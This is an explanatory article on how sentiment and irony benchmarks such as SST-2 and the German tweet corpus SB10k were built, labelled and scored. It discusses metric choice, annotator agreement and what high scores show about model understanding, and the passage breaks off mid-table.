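# Sentiment and irony benchmarks as measures of language-model understanding: SST-2, SB10k and the limits of high accuracy scores

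## What sentiment and irony tests ask and how they are scored

Sentiment analysis identifies the attitude a text expresses, in its simplest form by classifying the text's polarity as positive, negative or neutral. Irony detection is the related task of deciding whether a writer means what the words literally state. Researchers measure progress on both with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts with a correct answer attached to each. One of the best known is SST-2, which consists of sentences from English film reviews. *A Twitter Corpus and Benchmark Resources for German Sentiment Analysis* (Cieliebak, Deriu and colleagues, 2017) presented another, SB10k, a corpus of about 10,000 German tweets. Whether a high score is evidence that a language model understands what it reads depends a good deal on what the test requires and what the score measures.

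### Three sentences under three tests

A binary sentiment test has two possible answers, positive and negative. A ternary test adds neutral, and an irony test has the answers ironic and not ironic.

| Sentence | Binary | Ternary | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting is superb and I would happily watch it again." | positive | positive | not ironic |
| "The acting is superb, but the plot makes no sense." | a forced choice | arguably any of the three | not ironic |
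| "Oh good, another three hours of a man staring at the sea." | negative | negative | ironic |

The plainly positive sentence is easy to label. The mixed one fits neither label in a binary test, so somebody has to decide whether the acting outweighs the plot. A ternary test allows the label "neutral", but a sentence with two strong opinions is not neutral in the way that "the film lasts two hours" is. The ironic sentence is negative only to a reader who sees the irony, so a model that takes "good" literally will get it wrong on all three tests. A model may also correctly answer "negative" for a poor reason, for instance because "another three hours" appears mostly in bad reviews. A surface feature like this, which predicts the answer without any interpretation of the sentence, is called a shortcut.

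*A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) lists mixed and ironic sentences among several kinds that are hard to label. "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" is good or bad news depending on which team the reader supports. A matter-of-fact report that a war has created millions of refugees describes something terrible without expressing any feeling. Sarcasm is hard to label because the writer may be in a positive mood, enjoying the mockery, while having a negative attitude toward its target.

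Mohammad's remedy is a questionnaire with five options, including one for sarcasm, ridicule or mockery and one for language that is partly positive and partly negative. Mohammad also instructs annotators to pick the answer that most others would pick, even if they read the text differently themselves. Each label is therefore a guess about how most people would read the text. Mohammad also warns that long instructions can backfire, since annotators may not follow the subtleties.

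*SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018) describes a contest in which systems had to decide whether an English tweet was ironic and, in a separate subtask, which type of irony it contained.

### How a benchmark works

Each item in a benchmark, here a sentence or a tweet, has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. Gold labels usually come from annotators, people who label the texts for the dataset's makers. Where annotators differ, a vote or an average normally settles the label. A gold label is therefore much less certain than a measurable property of the text, such as its length. If careful readers would agree that a label is wrong, it is a label error. If competent readers can reasonably label a text in more than one way, the text has label ambiguity, as the mixed sentence above does whatever its label. Both limit the score that any model is likely to reach.

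The makers then split the items into a training set, whose labels a model may learn from, and a test set, which is used only for scoring. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine English tasks, includes SST-2 with about 67,000 training items and 1,800 test items. A team runs its system on the test texts and uploads the outputs to a website, which returns a score for each task and their average. The test data for four of the nine datasets are private, which helps prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their labels in a model's training data. Contamination would let a model reproduce an answer without working it out.

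Researchers run models on the test part either after fine-tuning or zero-shot. A fine-tuned model has already learned from a large body of general text, and its developers train it further on labelled examples of the task, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs resemble the gold labels. A zero-shot model receives an instruction, such as "label this review positive, neutral or negative", but no labelled examples. The difference affects what a score means, because fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise opinions but also teaches it where these particular annotators drew the lines between labels. A zero-shot model has to infer those lines from the wording of the instruction.

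A model can score much higher on a binary sentiment test than on a ternary one drawn from the same texts. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested fine-tuned and zero-shot models on the same 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews, labelled positive, negative or neutral. The best fine-tuned model, a version of the Turkish model BERTurk, got 83.7% right. Qwen3:32B, the best of the zero-shot models that answered every item, got 77.3%. BERTurk correctly identified 61% of the neutral reviews and Qwen3 only 31%. Without the 288 neutral reviews, Qwen3 scored 90.8% and BERTurk 90.4%, so the neutral class accounts for the entire gap. The result is a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do, because the zero-shot models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and preprocessing had stripped common function words from the reviews.

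In other comparisons, fine-tuned models have a smaller lead over zero-shot models, or none. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment. Fine-tuned models still beat most zero-shot models at classifying genre and topic, where the labels depend on specific guidelines. For emotion labels, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) puts the leading zero-shot systems between zero and about two points below fine-tuned models on average, with large differences in either direction on individual datasets. Fine-tuning seems to help more the further a dataset's labels depart from what an ordinary reader of the instruction would assume.

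### Four ways to score the answers

Accuracy is the share of items that a model labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews, half of them positive:

| | Model: positive | Model: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: positive | 46 | 4 |
| Gold: negative | 7 | 43 |

Its accuracy is (46 + 43) ÷ 100, or 89%. GLUE scores SST-2 by accuracy, which is adequate when the classes are roughly equal in size.

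It misleads when one class is rare. Suppose that only 20 of 100 tweets are ironic:

| | Model: ironic | Model: not ironic |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: ironic | 10 | 10 |
| Gold: not ironic | 5 | 75 |

Accuracy is 85%, which sounds respectable until one notices that a program with the fixed output "not ironic" would get 80%. F1 concentrates on the class of interest. It combines precision, the share of the model's "ironic" labels that are right (10 of 15, or 0.67), with recall, the share of the ironic tweets that the model finds (10 of 20, or 0.50):

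F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.57, and the program that always gives the same output gets 0. Van Hee and colleagues report their irony contest results in F1.

With three classes there are three F1 values, one per class, and macro-F1 is their plain average. Take 100 tweets with ternary labels:

| | Model: positive | Model: neutral | Model: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
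| Gold: positive | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Gold: neutral | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Gold: negative | 2 | 1 | 37 |

Accuracy is 78%. The class F1 values are 0.82 for positive, 0.36 for neutral and 0.88 for negative, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.69. The small neutral class counts as much as each of the others, so the model's weakness there pulls the score down. Macro-F1 can also refer to a second formula, in which some researchers average precision and recall over the classes first and then combine the two averages. For this table, that gives 0.71. Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank models differently.

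The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of a binary table. Write TP for items that are positive in both the gold labels and the model's output, TN for items negative in both, FP for those the model wrongly labels positive and FN for those it wrongly labels negative. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. Its use is clearest on a lopsided test such as this one, with 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones:

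| | Model: positive | Model: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: positive | 86 | 4 |
| Gold: negative | 9 | 1 |

Accuracy is 87% and F1 for the positive class is 0.93, but the model can barely tell the classes apart, as its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.08 shows. MCC also has a generalised form for three or more classes. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that an additional error can sometimes raise MCC.

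The choice of metric can change which system wins. Opitz rescored a 2017 contest in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers had ranked the systems by macro recall, which is the share of each class that a system correctly identifies, averaged over the classes. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall was also far more even, between 64% and 70% for each class, whereas one of the two joint winners had 88% for one class and 51% for another. Opitz then read 42 overview papers of similar contests, and fewer than a quarter gave the formula for their metric.

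### Measuring agreement between people

Chance also affects agreement between annotators. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that it is hard to compare across datasets. Two people who label at random will agree on about half the items if there are two equally likely labels, and on about a third if there are three. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. If each annotator gives 95% of items one label and 5% the other, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

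Chance-corrected measures deal with this by asking how much better than chance the annotators did. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Krippendorff (2011) works through a small example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. Two observers each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Between them they used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095, which means that agreeing on six of the ten items was hardly better than chance.

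Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can treat a disagreement between positive and negative as worse than one between positive and neutral. Cohen's kappa, a related coefficient for two annotators, estimates chance agreement from how often each person uses each label. For Meg and Owen, it is 0.091. Such scores are often described as "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that the thresholds for these terms are not universally accepted. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because, as Artstein and Poesio observe, two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

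### What "understanding" could mean here

A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the gold labels. Whether that counts as understanding depends on which of three definitions of the word is used.

The least demanding is label matching: the model reproduces the gold labels of one test on items it has not seen. Robust judgement is more demanding, because the model must still get the polarity right when someone rewords the sentence, inserts a "not" or moves from film reviews to tweets. Wang and colleagues meant something like this when they called human understanding "general, flexible, and robust" and contrasted it with detecting superficial correspondences. The most demanding is grasp of meaning, which requires understanding what the writer is getting at. For the remark about the sea, that would include recognising that the writer is bored and is using "good" to mock the film.

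A model that relies on shortcuts can match the gold labels without robust judgement, and people can miss those labels even when they understand the text. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave non-expert workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each GLUE task, and the workers averaged 87.1 across the suite. That average includes tasks other than sentiment, but some of the missing points probably reflect unfamiliar labelling rules and doubtful labels rather than a failure to understand English.

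This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot measure a construct such as personality directly and must infer it from indicators. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too. Sentiment is an awkward construct because, according to *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (2023), the field has no agreed definition of its core concepts and has mostly relied on binary and ternary labels instead.

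Benchmark papers often give no evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of this, called construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because chance-corrected agreement between reviewers who coded the same papers was only 0.524.

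The evidence needed depends on the claim. To show how well a model matches a test's labels, a score on uncontaminated test items is enough if it has a margin of error. A score of 95% on 1,800 items has a sampling margin of about one percentage point either way.

Robust judgement requires tests that change the wording or source of the texts while keeping the correct answer clear. Comparing scores across benchmarks also helps. If SST-2 measures a general skill at reading sentiment, models that do well on it should also do well on other sentiment tests (convergent validity), and SST-2 scores should correlate more weakly with scores on unrelated tests, such as arithmetic (discriminant validity). A score that correlates equally with every other test may reflect little more than the model's overall quality.

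Grasp of meaning is the hardest to test, because a one-word label shows little about how the model chose it. Irony tests it better than plain reviews do, since the answer depends on something the words do not state, although irony items can contain shortcuts too. A model would give better evidence if it could identify the target of the remark about the sea, explain why "good" is not praise, and recognise a setting in which the same words would be sincere, such as a message from someone who loves slow films. Studies of a model's internal workings could also show whether its answer depends on a representation of the writer's attitude or only on the presence of particular words.

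## How SST-2 and SB10k were built

Three people judged the sentiment of each text in the data behind SST-2, and three judged each tweet in SB10k. The two teams differed in how they picked texts, combined the three judgements and handled texts that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Those choices affect what a score on either benchmark can show.

### From a film review to SST-2

SST-2 is a simplified form of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues at Stanford University introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Its sentences come from a collection of 10,662 short excerpts from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005. Pang and Lee labelled an excerpt positive if the site marked the full review "fresh" and negative if it marked the review "rotten".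 Socher and colleagues found that these labels did not always fit the excerpts. One excerpt said that a film "feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine", but it was labelled positive because the full review gave the film three stars out of five.

The team therefore collected new labels from readers, recording how they interpreted a sentence from a review instead of the critic's verdict on the film, which the old labels had recorded.

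They first cleaned the excerpts by restoring capital letters from the original web pages, repairing quotation marks and dropping 57 foreign-language reviews, which left 10,605 excerpts. Some excerpts contain more than one sentence, so the total was 11,855 sentences.

A parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, then split every sentence in two and kept splitting the parts in two until it reached single words. A sentence with n words and punctuation marks yields 2n − 1 pieces, counting the sentence itself. The treebank sentence "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny." has seven words and two punctuation marks, so it yields 17 pieces. The whole treebank contains 215,154 different phrases, from single words to full sentences.

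Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, rated every phrase. Each task had ten randomly chosen phrases, so a worker might see "surprisingly funny" without the rest of the sentence. Three workers rated each phrase, for a total of about 645,000 ratings. They used a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive, that started at neutral. The instructions gave "the newspaper" and "We" as examples of neutral phrases and warned that the task was highly subjective, but they included no rule for irony or mixed opinions.

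In the example, "disturbing" was rated negative, "funny" positive, and both "dark" and "dark and disturbing" neutral. The full sentence was rated positive. Socher and colleagues wanted ratings at every level so that a model could learn how the parts of a sentence combine. Their model labelled 85.4% of sentences correctly when trained on all the phrases, but 79.8% when trained only on whole sentences.

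The gold label comes from the average of the three slider positions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Five equal bands give the five classes: very negative up to 0.2, negative up to 0.4, neutral up to 0.6, positive up to 0.8 and very positive above that. "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" averaged 0.93, or very positive. "Light, cute and forgettable" averaged 0.6, on the border between neutral and positive. If one worker moves the slider by one position, the average changes by 1/72, or about 0.014, which can change the class of a phrase near a border.

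Averaging can also hide disagreement among the workers. A phrase averages 0.5 if all three put the slider at position 13, the centre, but also if they choose positions 3, 13 and 23. In both cases the phrase is labelled neutral, although in the first it probably expresses no opinion and in the second its readers disagree sharply.

Researchers call the five-class version SST-5. To make SST-2, they merge the two negative classes and the two positive ones, and discard the neutral class. The counts below come from two sources. *Supervised sentiment analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Potts, one of the treebank's creators, gives the number of sentences before and after the neutral ones are removed. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, gives the exact sizes in the GLUE suite. The first two figures for the test part are calculated by subtraction.

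| Part | All sentences | Neutral, discarded | Sentences left | Items in GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,544 | 1,624 | 6,920 | 67,349 |
| Validation | 1,101 | 229 | 872 | 872 |
| Test | 2,210 | 389 | 1,821 | 1,821 |

The cut removes 2,242 sentences, or 19% of the treebank. GLUE's training set still has almost ten times as many items as there are sentences left, because it also includes phrases from those sentences. About nine in ten of its items must be phrases. Wang and colleagues write that they use only sentence-level labels, which fits the validation and test sets but cannot be true of the training set.

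SST-2 samples on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, include "scant" (negative), "considerable aplomb" (positive) and "too ludicrous" (negative). Another listing there has "funny yet" as positive. The items are in lower case, without the capitals that the Stanford team had restored. Some fragments have a polarity label but no obvious opinion, such as "acted by diane lane and richard gere", which is labelled positive.

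A model fine-tuned on this version learns mostly from fragments, and its developers then test it on complete sentences. The name "SST-2" does not always refer to the same training data, so two models "trained on SST-2" may have learned from very different amounts of text. A description on Hugging Face gives 76,961 labels for the binary task with phrases and 6,920 without them.

Some GLUE tasks have private test data, but anyone can look up SST-2's test sentences and their ratings in the treebank, so contamination is possible.

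Without a neutral class, SST-2 no longer tests whether a model can recognise that a text contains no opinion or balances praise and criticism evenly. A model that labels "The film lasts two hours" as positive is not penalised, because the sentences that readers rated as neutral were removed. There is a reasonable case for removing them, since a small change in one rating can move a sentence into or out of the neutral band, and the polarity of the remaining sentences is more certain. Those sentences are also easier to classify, as the scores on the Turkish shopping reviews showed.

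### From a tweet to SB10k

A test without a neutral class suits film reviews better than tweets. Most reviewers state an opinion, whereas Cieliebak and colleagues note that most tweets contain none. They selected tweets for SB10k largely in an attempt to include more that did.

The SB10k team started from a random tenth of all tweets published between August and October 2013. They kept only the tweets that a language-identification program classified as German with confidence above 0.999, which left about 5.3 million. From these they wanted 10,000 tweets on varied topics, with a balanced mix of sentiments.

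For variety, the SB10k team sorted the tweets into 2,500 clusters by the words they contained. The team planned to take four tweets from each cluster, one positive, one negative, one mixed and one neutral. Nobody had labelled the tweets yet, so the team guessed their sentiment with a list of German words that usually carry a positive or negative meaning. They classed a tweet as "probably positive" if it had at least one positive word and no negative ones, "probably negative" if the reverse was true, "probably mixed" if it had both kinds, and "probably neutral" if it had neither.

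The rule would class the invented tweet "Schöner Bahnhof, schlechter Kaffee" ("Nice station, bad coffee") as probably mixed, because it contains a positive and a negative word. That would have improved its chances of selection, since the team found that probably mixed tweets tended not to be neutral and chose mainly from this group, accepting some loss of variety. The finished corpus still has 10.7% more distinct words than random samples of tweets.

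The annotators were 34 students of computer science or linguistics. Three of them, chosen at random, labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unknown, using "unknown" when they could not decide on the sentiment. They could also flag a tweet as not German. Their instructions were to label the sentiment the tweet expresses and ignore their own reaction to it. For example, a supporter of the losing team should still label a tweet celebrating a goal as positive.

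This removes one source of disagreement, but it does not settle how to label irony. An annotator who reads "Great, the train is late again" could label it positive for its cheerful wording or negative for the annoyance behind it. The annotators saw several examples along with the instruction, but Cieliebak and colleagues describe no rule for such cases.

Each tweet received the label that at least two of its three annotators chose, or "unknown" if all three chose different labels. If the votes for the station tweet are "mixed", "mixed" and "negative", it becomes "mixed". If they are "mixed", "negative" and "neutral", it becomes "unknown". The "unknown" class therefore contains both tweets that at least two annotators found undecidable and tweets on which the annotators disagreed, even if each of them was sure.

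| Label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,682 | 17.2% |
| Negative | 1,077 | 11.0% |
| Neutral | 5,266 | 53.8% |
| Mixed | 330 | 3.4% |
| Unknown | 1,428 | 14.6% |
| Total | 9,783 | 100% |

The published table prints the total as 9,738, apparently with two digits swapped, since the counts add up to 9,783.

The team tried to balance the dataset by choosing mainly tweets with both positive and negative words, but only 330 ended up labelled as mixed and more than half as neutral. Evidently a tweet can contain both kinds of words without expressing two opinions, or even one. For example, "good" appears in "good morning", and a negative word may be part of a headline that the writer is only sharing.

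The failure may have made SB10k a better test in one respect. Many of its neutral tweets must contain emotional vocabulary, so a model that only looks for such words will make mistakes on them. But the corpus is not a representative sample of German Twitter, so a model's score on it is a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary tweets. Agreement between the annotators was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, which makes the labels less reliable than they might seem from the vote.

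### What a fixed answer scores

Researchers who want three classes can use the 8,025 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. With so many neutral tweets among them, a program can score quite well without reading anything. If its answer is always "neutral", it gets 5,266 of the 8,025 right, an accuracy of 65.6%. For the neutral class, its recall is 1 and its precision 0.656:

F1 (neutral) = 2 × 0.656 × 1 ÷ (0.656 + 1) = 0.79

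F1 is 0 for the other two classes, so macro-F1 is 0.79 ÷ 3, or 0.26. Cieliebak and colleagues instead average the positive F1 and the negative F1, which was the standard measure in SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. This average leaves out the neutral F1, so the program scores 0.

| Fixed answer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Mean of positive and negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65.6% | 0.26 | 0 |
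| Positive | 21.0% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Negative | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A program that always answers "positive" does best of the three by the paper's measure, although it is wrong about nearly four tweets in five. A model gets no direct credit for finding the neutral tweets, which make up two thirds of the usable data. Neutral tweets affect the measure only indirectly, because a model that labels a neutral tweet positive lowers its precision on the positive class.

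The same accuracy therefore means less on SB10k than on SST-2. In the SST-2 validation set, 444 of the 872 sentences are positive, so always answering "positive" scores 50.9%. An accuracy of 70% would be 19 points better than that, but on SB10k it would be only about four points better than always answering "neutral". The F1 score for neutral tweets is even less informative. Cieliebak and colleagues' neural network scored 0.81 after training on SB10k, while always answering "neutral" scores 0.79.

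The small number of negative tweets also makes the scores less reliable. The team tested its systems on a random tenth of the corpus, which would contain about 108 negative tweets. Half of the main measure depends on these, so a few unusual tweets can shift the result.

### Later versions of the data

Tweet corpora of that period usually circulated as lists of links or identifiers, and users had to download the texts from Twitter themselves. SB10k seems to have circulated this way too. When someone deletes a tweet or closes an account, anyone who downloads such a corpus afterwards gets fewer tweets.

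A later copy of SB10k on Hugging Face includes the text of the tweets. In March 2024 it had about 7,480 rows, some 550 fewer than the 8,025 tweets in the three usable classes. Deleted tweets could explain the gap. The same person also uploaded a version of PotTS, another German tweet corpus, and left out all 488 tweets labelled as mixed. Scores from different years may therefore be based on different sets of tweets under the same name.

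Guhr, Schumann and colleagues (2020) combined SB10k with other corpora to train a general sentiment model for German, described in *Training a Broad-Coverage German Sentiment Classification Model for Dialog Systems*. *From dictionaries to LLMs* (Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt, 2025) reports that it is still one of the few ready-made models for the language. Anyone who tests the model on SB10k has to make sure that the test tweets were not in its training data.

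The version of SB10k most widely used to compare language models is probably the one in ScandEval, a suite of tests in several European languages now called EuroEval. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) cut SB10k down to 1,024 tweets for training, 256 for validation and 1,024 for testing, with three labels. With 1,024 test tweets, an accuracy of 65% has a sampling margin of about three percentage points either way. To reduce the effect of chance, they run each model ten times and resample the test items for each run.

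The English test uses SST-5, which includes the neutral sentences that SST-2 lacks. "Very negative" is merged into negative and "very positive" into positive. For models that generate text, the prompt includes 12 labelled examples before each test item, a setup between fine-tuning and zero-shot use. The English prompt calls the examples tweets, although they are sentences from film reviews. This could mislead a model about who wrote them and why, but it is unclear whether it affects the scores.

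### What "neutral" covers

ScandEval's German and English tests have the same three labels, but "neutral" means something different in each. In the treebank, it is the middle of a scale, and a sentence can end up there for several reasons. In SB10k, it is one of five options, alongside separate options for mixed and undecidable tweets. The table shows what happens to four kinds of text in the different versions.

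| Kind of text | SST-5 | SST-2 | SB10k, all labels | SB10k, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | neutral | left out | neutral | neutral |
| Praise and criticism in balance | usually neutral | usually left out | mixed | left out |
| Mild approval | neutral or positive | left out or positive | neutral or positive | neutral or positive |
| Readers give three different answers | depends on the average | depends on the average | unknown | left out |

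If the treebank's raters put the earlier example, "The acting is superb, but the plot makes no sense," near the middle, "neutral" is the correct answer in the English test. If it were a German tweet and two annotators had chosen "mixed", the three-class test would exclude it. A model that consistently labelled balanced opinions neutral would therefore gain points in English, but this would hardly affect its German score. Part of any difference between the two scores would then come from the labels rather than from how well the model reads either language.

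Mild opinions are hard to label in both datasets. "A perfectly watchable film", for example, is faint praise. An SST-2 worker can move the slider one or two positions to the right of centre, and the average rating determines the class. An SB10k annotator has five options and must decide whether faint praise counts as positive. Cieliebak and colleagues do not report a rule for this.

Potts later helped build *DynaSent* (Potts and Geiger, 2020), a three-class benchmark of 121,634 English sentences that gave more attention to the neutral class. Five workers checked each sentence. *DynaSent* presents evidence that its neutral class is more coherent than those of other benchmarks, which supports the suspicion that the older neutral classes combine several kinds of text.

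The ambiguity is worse for a zero-shot model, which can lose points by applying a sensible definition of "neutral" that differs from the annotators'. If it labels a faintly approving sentence positive and the gold label is neutral, the error is weak evidence that it misread the text. Labeling a plainly hostile review positive is a much more serious mistake, but accuracy and F1 count both simply as errors.

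## How far people agree on sentiment labels

SB10k's alpha of 0.39 means its annotators disagreed 61% as often as they would have by labelling at random with the same mix of labels. If their individual votes were distributed roughly like the final labels, two annotators gave the same label to about six tweets in ten.

Some pairs of the 34 students labelled only one tweet in common and others as many as 1,673, so Cieliebak and colleagues counted only pairs that shared at least 50. Agreement between these pairs, measured by alpha, had a standard deviation of 0.12. Some of that variation is noise, because alpha is imprecise for a pair with only 50 tweets in common, but some of it probably reflects students interpreting tweets differently. If so, a tweet's label depends partly on which three students received it.

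*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) describes a collection that includes a much larger German corpus of 109,130 tweets. Cieliebak and colleagues took its alpha of 0.34 as a sign of "low-quality annotations" and gave this as a reason for building SB10k. That alpha is only 0.05 below SB10k's, which is weak support for their judgement. One of their two classifiers even scored higher on SB10k after training on the larger corpus (60.5) than after training on SB10k itself (57.0), though it had about eleven times as many training examples.

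The two alphas are not directly comparable. Mozetič and colleagues used three labels and a version of alpha that counts a disagreement between positive and negative four times as much as one involving neutral. For the German tweets, this weighting raises alpha by about 17%. SB10k's annotators had five labels, two of which do not fit on a scale from negative to positive. Both differences probably raise the larger corpus's alpha relative to SB10k's, so SB10k's advantage may be bigger than it looks. Even so, SB10k's alpha of 0.39 is just below the minimum of 0.4 that Mozetič and colleagues recommend as a rule of thumb.

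### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

A low alpha does not by itself show that annotators did poor work. It helps to know whether each annotator gives the same tweet the same label twice. Mozetič and colleagues could check this in their collection of more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, which 83 people labelled in an estimated 38 person-months. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones.

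| Language | One person, same label both times | Alpha | Two people, same label | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 0.74 | 68% | 0.61 |
| Polish | 81% | 0.76 | 61% | 0.57 |
| Slovenian | 71% | 0.68 | 60% | 0.49 |
| German | 81% | 0.67 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Spanish | 58% | 0.24 | 45% | 0.12 |

Annotators had low agreement on both German and Spanish tweets, for different reasons. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Each was fairly consistent, with self-agreement of 0.59 and 0.76, but the German annotators gave the same label to only half of the tweets they shared. They seem to have followed different rules. In Spanish, one person labelled more than 95% of the tweets, saw about 40,000 of them twice, and changed the label on roughly four in ten of those. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that the Spanish labelling was largely a waste of effort.

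When two annotators are each consistent but disagree with each other, they can agree on a common rule, or the dataset can keep both readings. Little can be done with labels that the same annotator would not give again, and Mozetič and colleagues recommend excluding annotators with low self-agreement. But self-agreement only measures consistency, so someone who labelled every tweet by its first emotional word would score very well.

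Annotators rarely give a tweet opposite labels. When two people labelled the same German tweet, one chose positive and the other negative 2.6% of the time, and only one chose neutral 48% of the time. For English tweets, the figures are 3.4% and 29%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a tweet expresses any attitude, or enough of one to count as positive or negative.

Subject matter affects agreement too. Alpha between annotators was 0.67 for Italian Facebook comments on conspiracy theories but 0.44 for English tweets about Dow Jones shares, which take some knowledge of financial terms to label. The people who labelled the share tweets were consistent with themselves (0.82), so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low agreement. Mozetič and colleagues also argue that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

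### What training and supervision can fix

Careful preparation raises agreement between annotators, but agreement stays well below 1. For the German corpus *PotTS*, Sidarenka (2016) had two trained annotators mark every opinion in 7,992 tweets, including the exact words that expressed it. After minimal training, they labelled half of the corpus, and their Cohen's kappa for these passages was 0.38. Sidarenka then highlighted the differences and let each annotator reconsider, which raised kappa to 0.68. Kappa for the finished corpus was 0.65, but this figure appears to include the revised half, so agreement on the newly labelled tweets was probably a little lower.

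These kappas measure agreement on words within tweets, so they cannot be compared with SB10k's 0.39. The kappas for polarity are more informative. Where both annotators had marked the same opinion, kappa for its polarity was 0.59, compared with 0.87 for individual emotional words and phrases. People agree more on whether a word such as "hate" is negative than on whether the statement containing it is. Smileys caused much of the disagreement. In one tweet, someone says they hate the Pirate Party, a small German party, and ends with a smiley, which could signal a joke, soften the remark or show pleasure in making it.

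The revision step also led the two annotators to swap habits on words such as "bomb" and "peace", which have emotional associations but do not express a judgment. One had usually marked these words and the other had usually left them out. After seeing the differences, each decided that the other had been right.

Agreement can also fall as annotation goes on. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label that three native speakers gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa treats all labels as equally likely by chance, so it tends to be higher than alpha when a few labels dominate. Two annotators gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which suggests that they had stopped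 thinking about each tweet. The annotators disagreed barely more often on long tweets than on short ones.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three people labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those with more than a day between the first label and the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to fatigue and university deadlines, and expect the same annotators would agree much more on the same tweets under a better schedule. This is plausible, but 0.98 is suspiciously high for a sentiment task. The software hid each annotator's labels from the others, but people working at the same time could still have talked. The early batches also had the shortest gaps and the freshest annotators, so the effects of timing and fatigue are hard to separate.

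The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, and better scheduling would probably not remove it. It occurred 1,448 times, compared with 420 for positive and neutral, even though the guidelines told annotators to label factual statements about bad events as neutral and explicit criticism as negative. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, so annotators still have to decide whether a statement only reports an event or also criticises.

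### Two relabellings of SST-2

People seem to do far better on SST-2. Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random sentences from the test set and had five crowd workers label each one positive or negative. The majority vote matched the gold label on 97.8% of the sentences and differed on about 11.

The 97.8% accuracy comes from a majority vote of five workers, and a single reader would do worse. If the workers made mistakes independently, each would need to be only 86% accurate for the majority to reach 97.8%. Real mistakes cluster on difficult sentences, where voting helps less, so the typical worker was probably more than 86% accurate.

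Nangia and Bowman then looked only at the sentences on which all five workers agreed. The workers matched the gold label on all of these, and BERT, a language model fine-tuned on SST-2 and close to the best of its day, scored 97.5%. Ambiguity cannot easily explain BERT's errors on these sentences, since five people with brief training all labelled them correctly, but there were at most a dozen such errors. BERT's error rate on the whole test set was 5.1%, about twice the 2.5% on these sentences, which suggests that at least half of its errors were on sentences that divided the workers.

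The other relabelling gave workers more options and produced much more disagreement. Potts and Geiger had five workers label every sentence in the treebank's validation set, including the neutral ones. Workers could choose positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed, and a label was assigned only if at least three of them chose it.

| New majority label | Originally positive | Originally negative | Originally neutral |
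|---|---|---|---|
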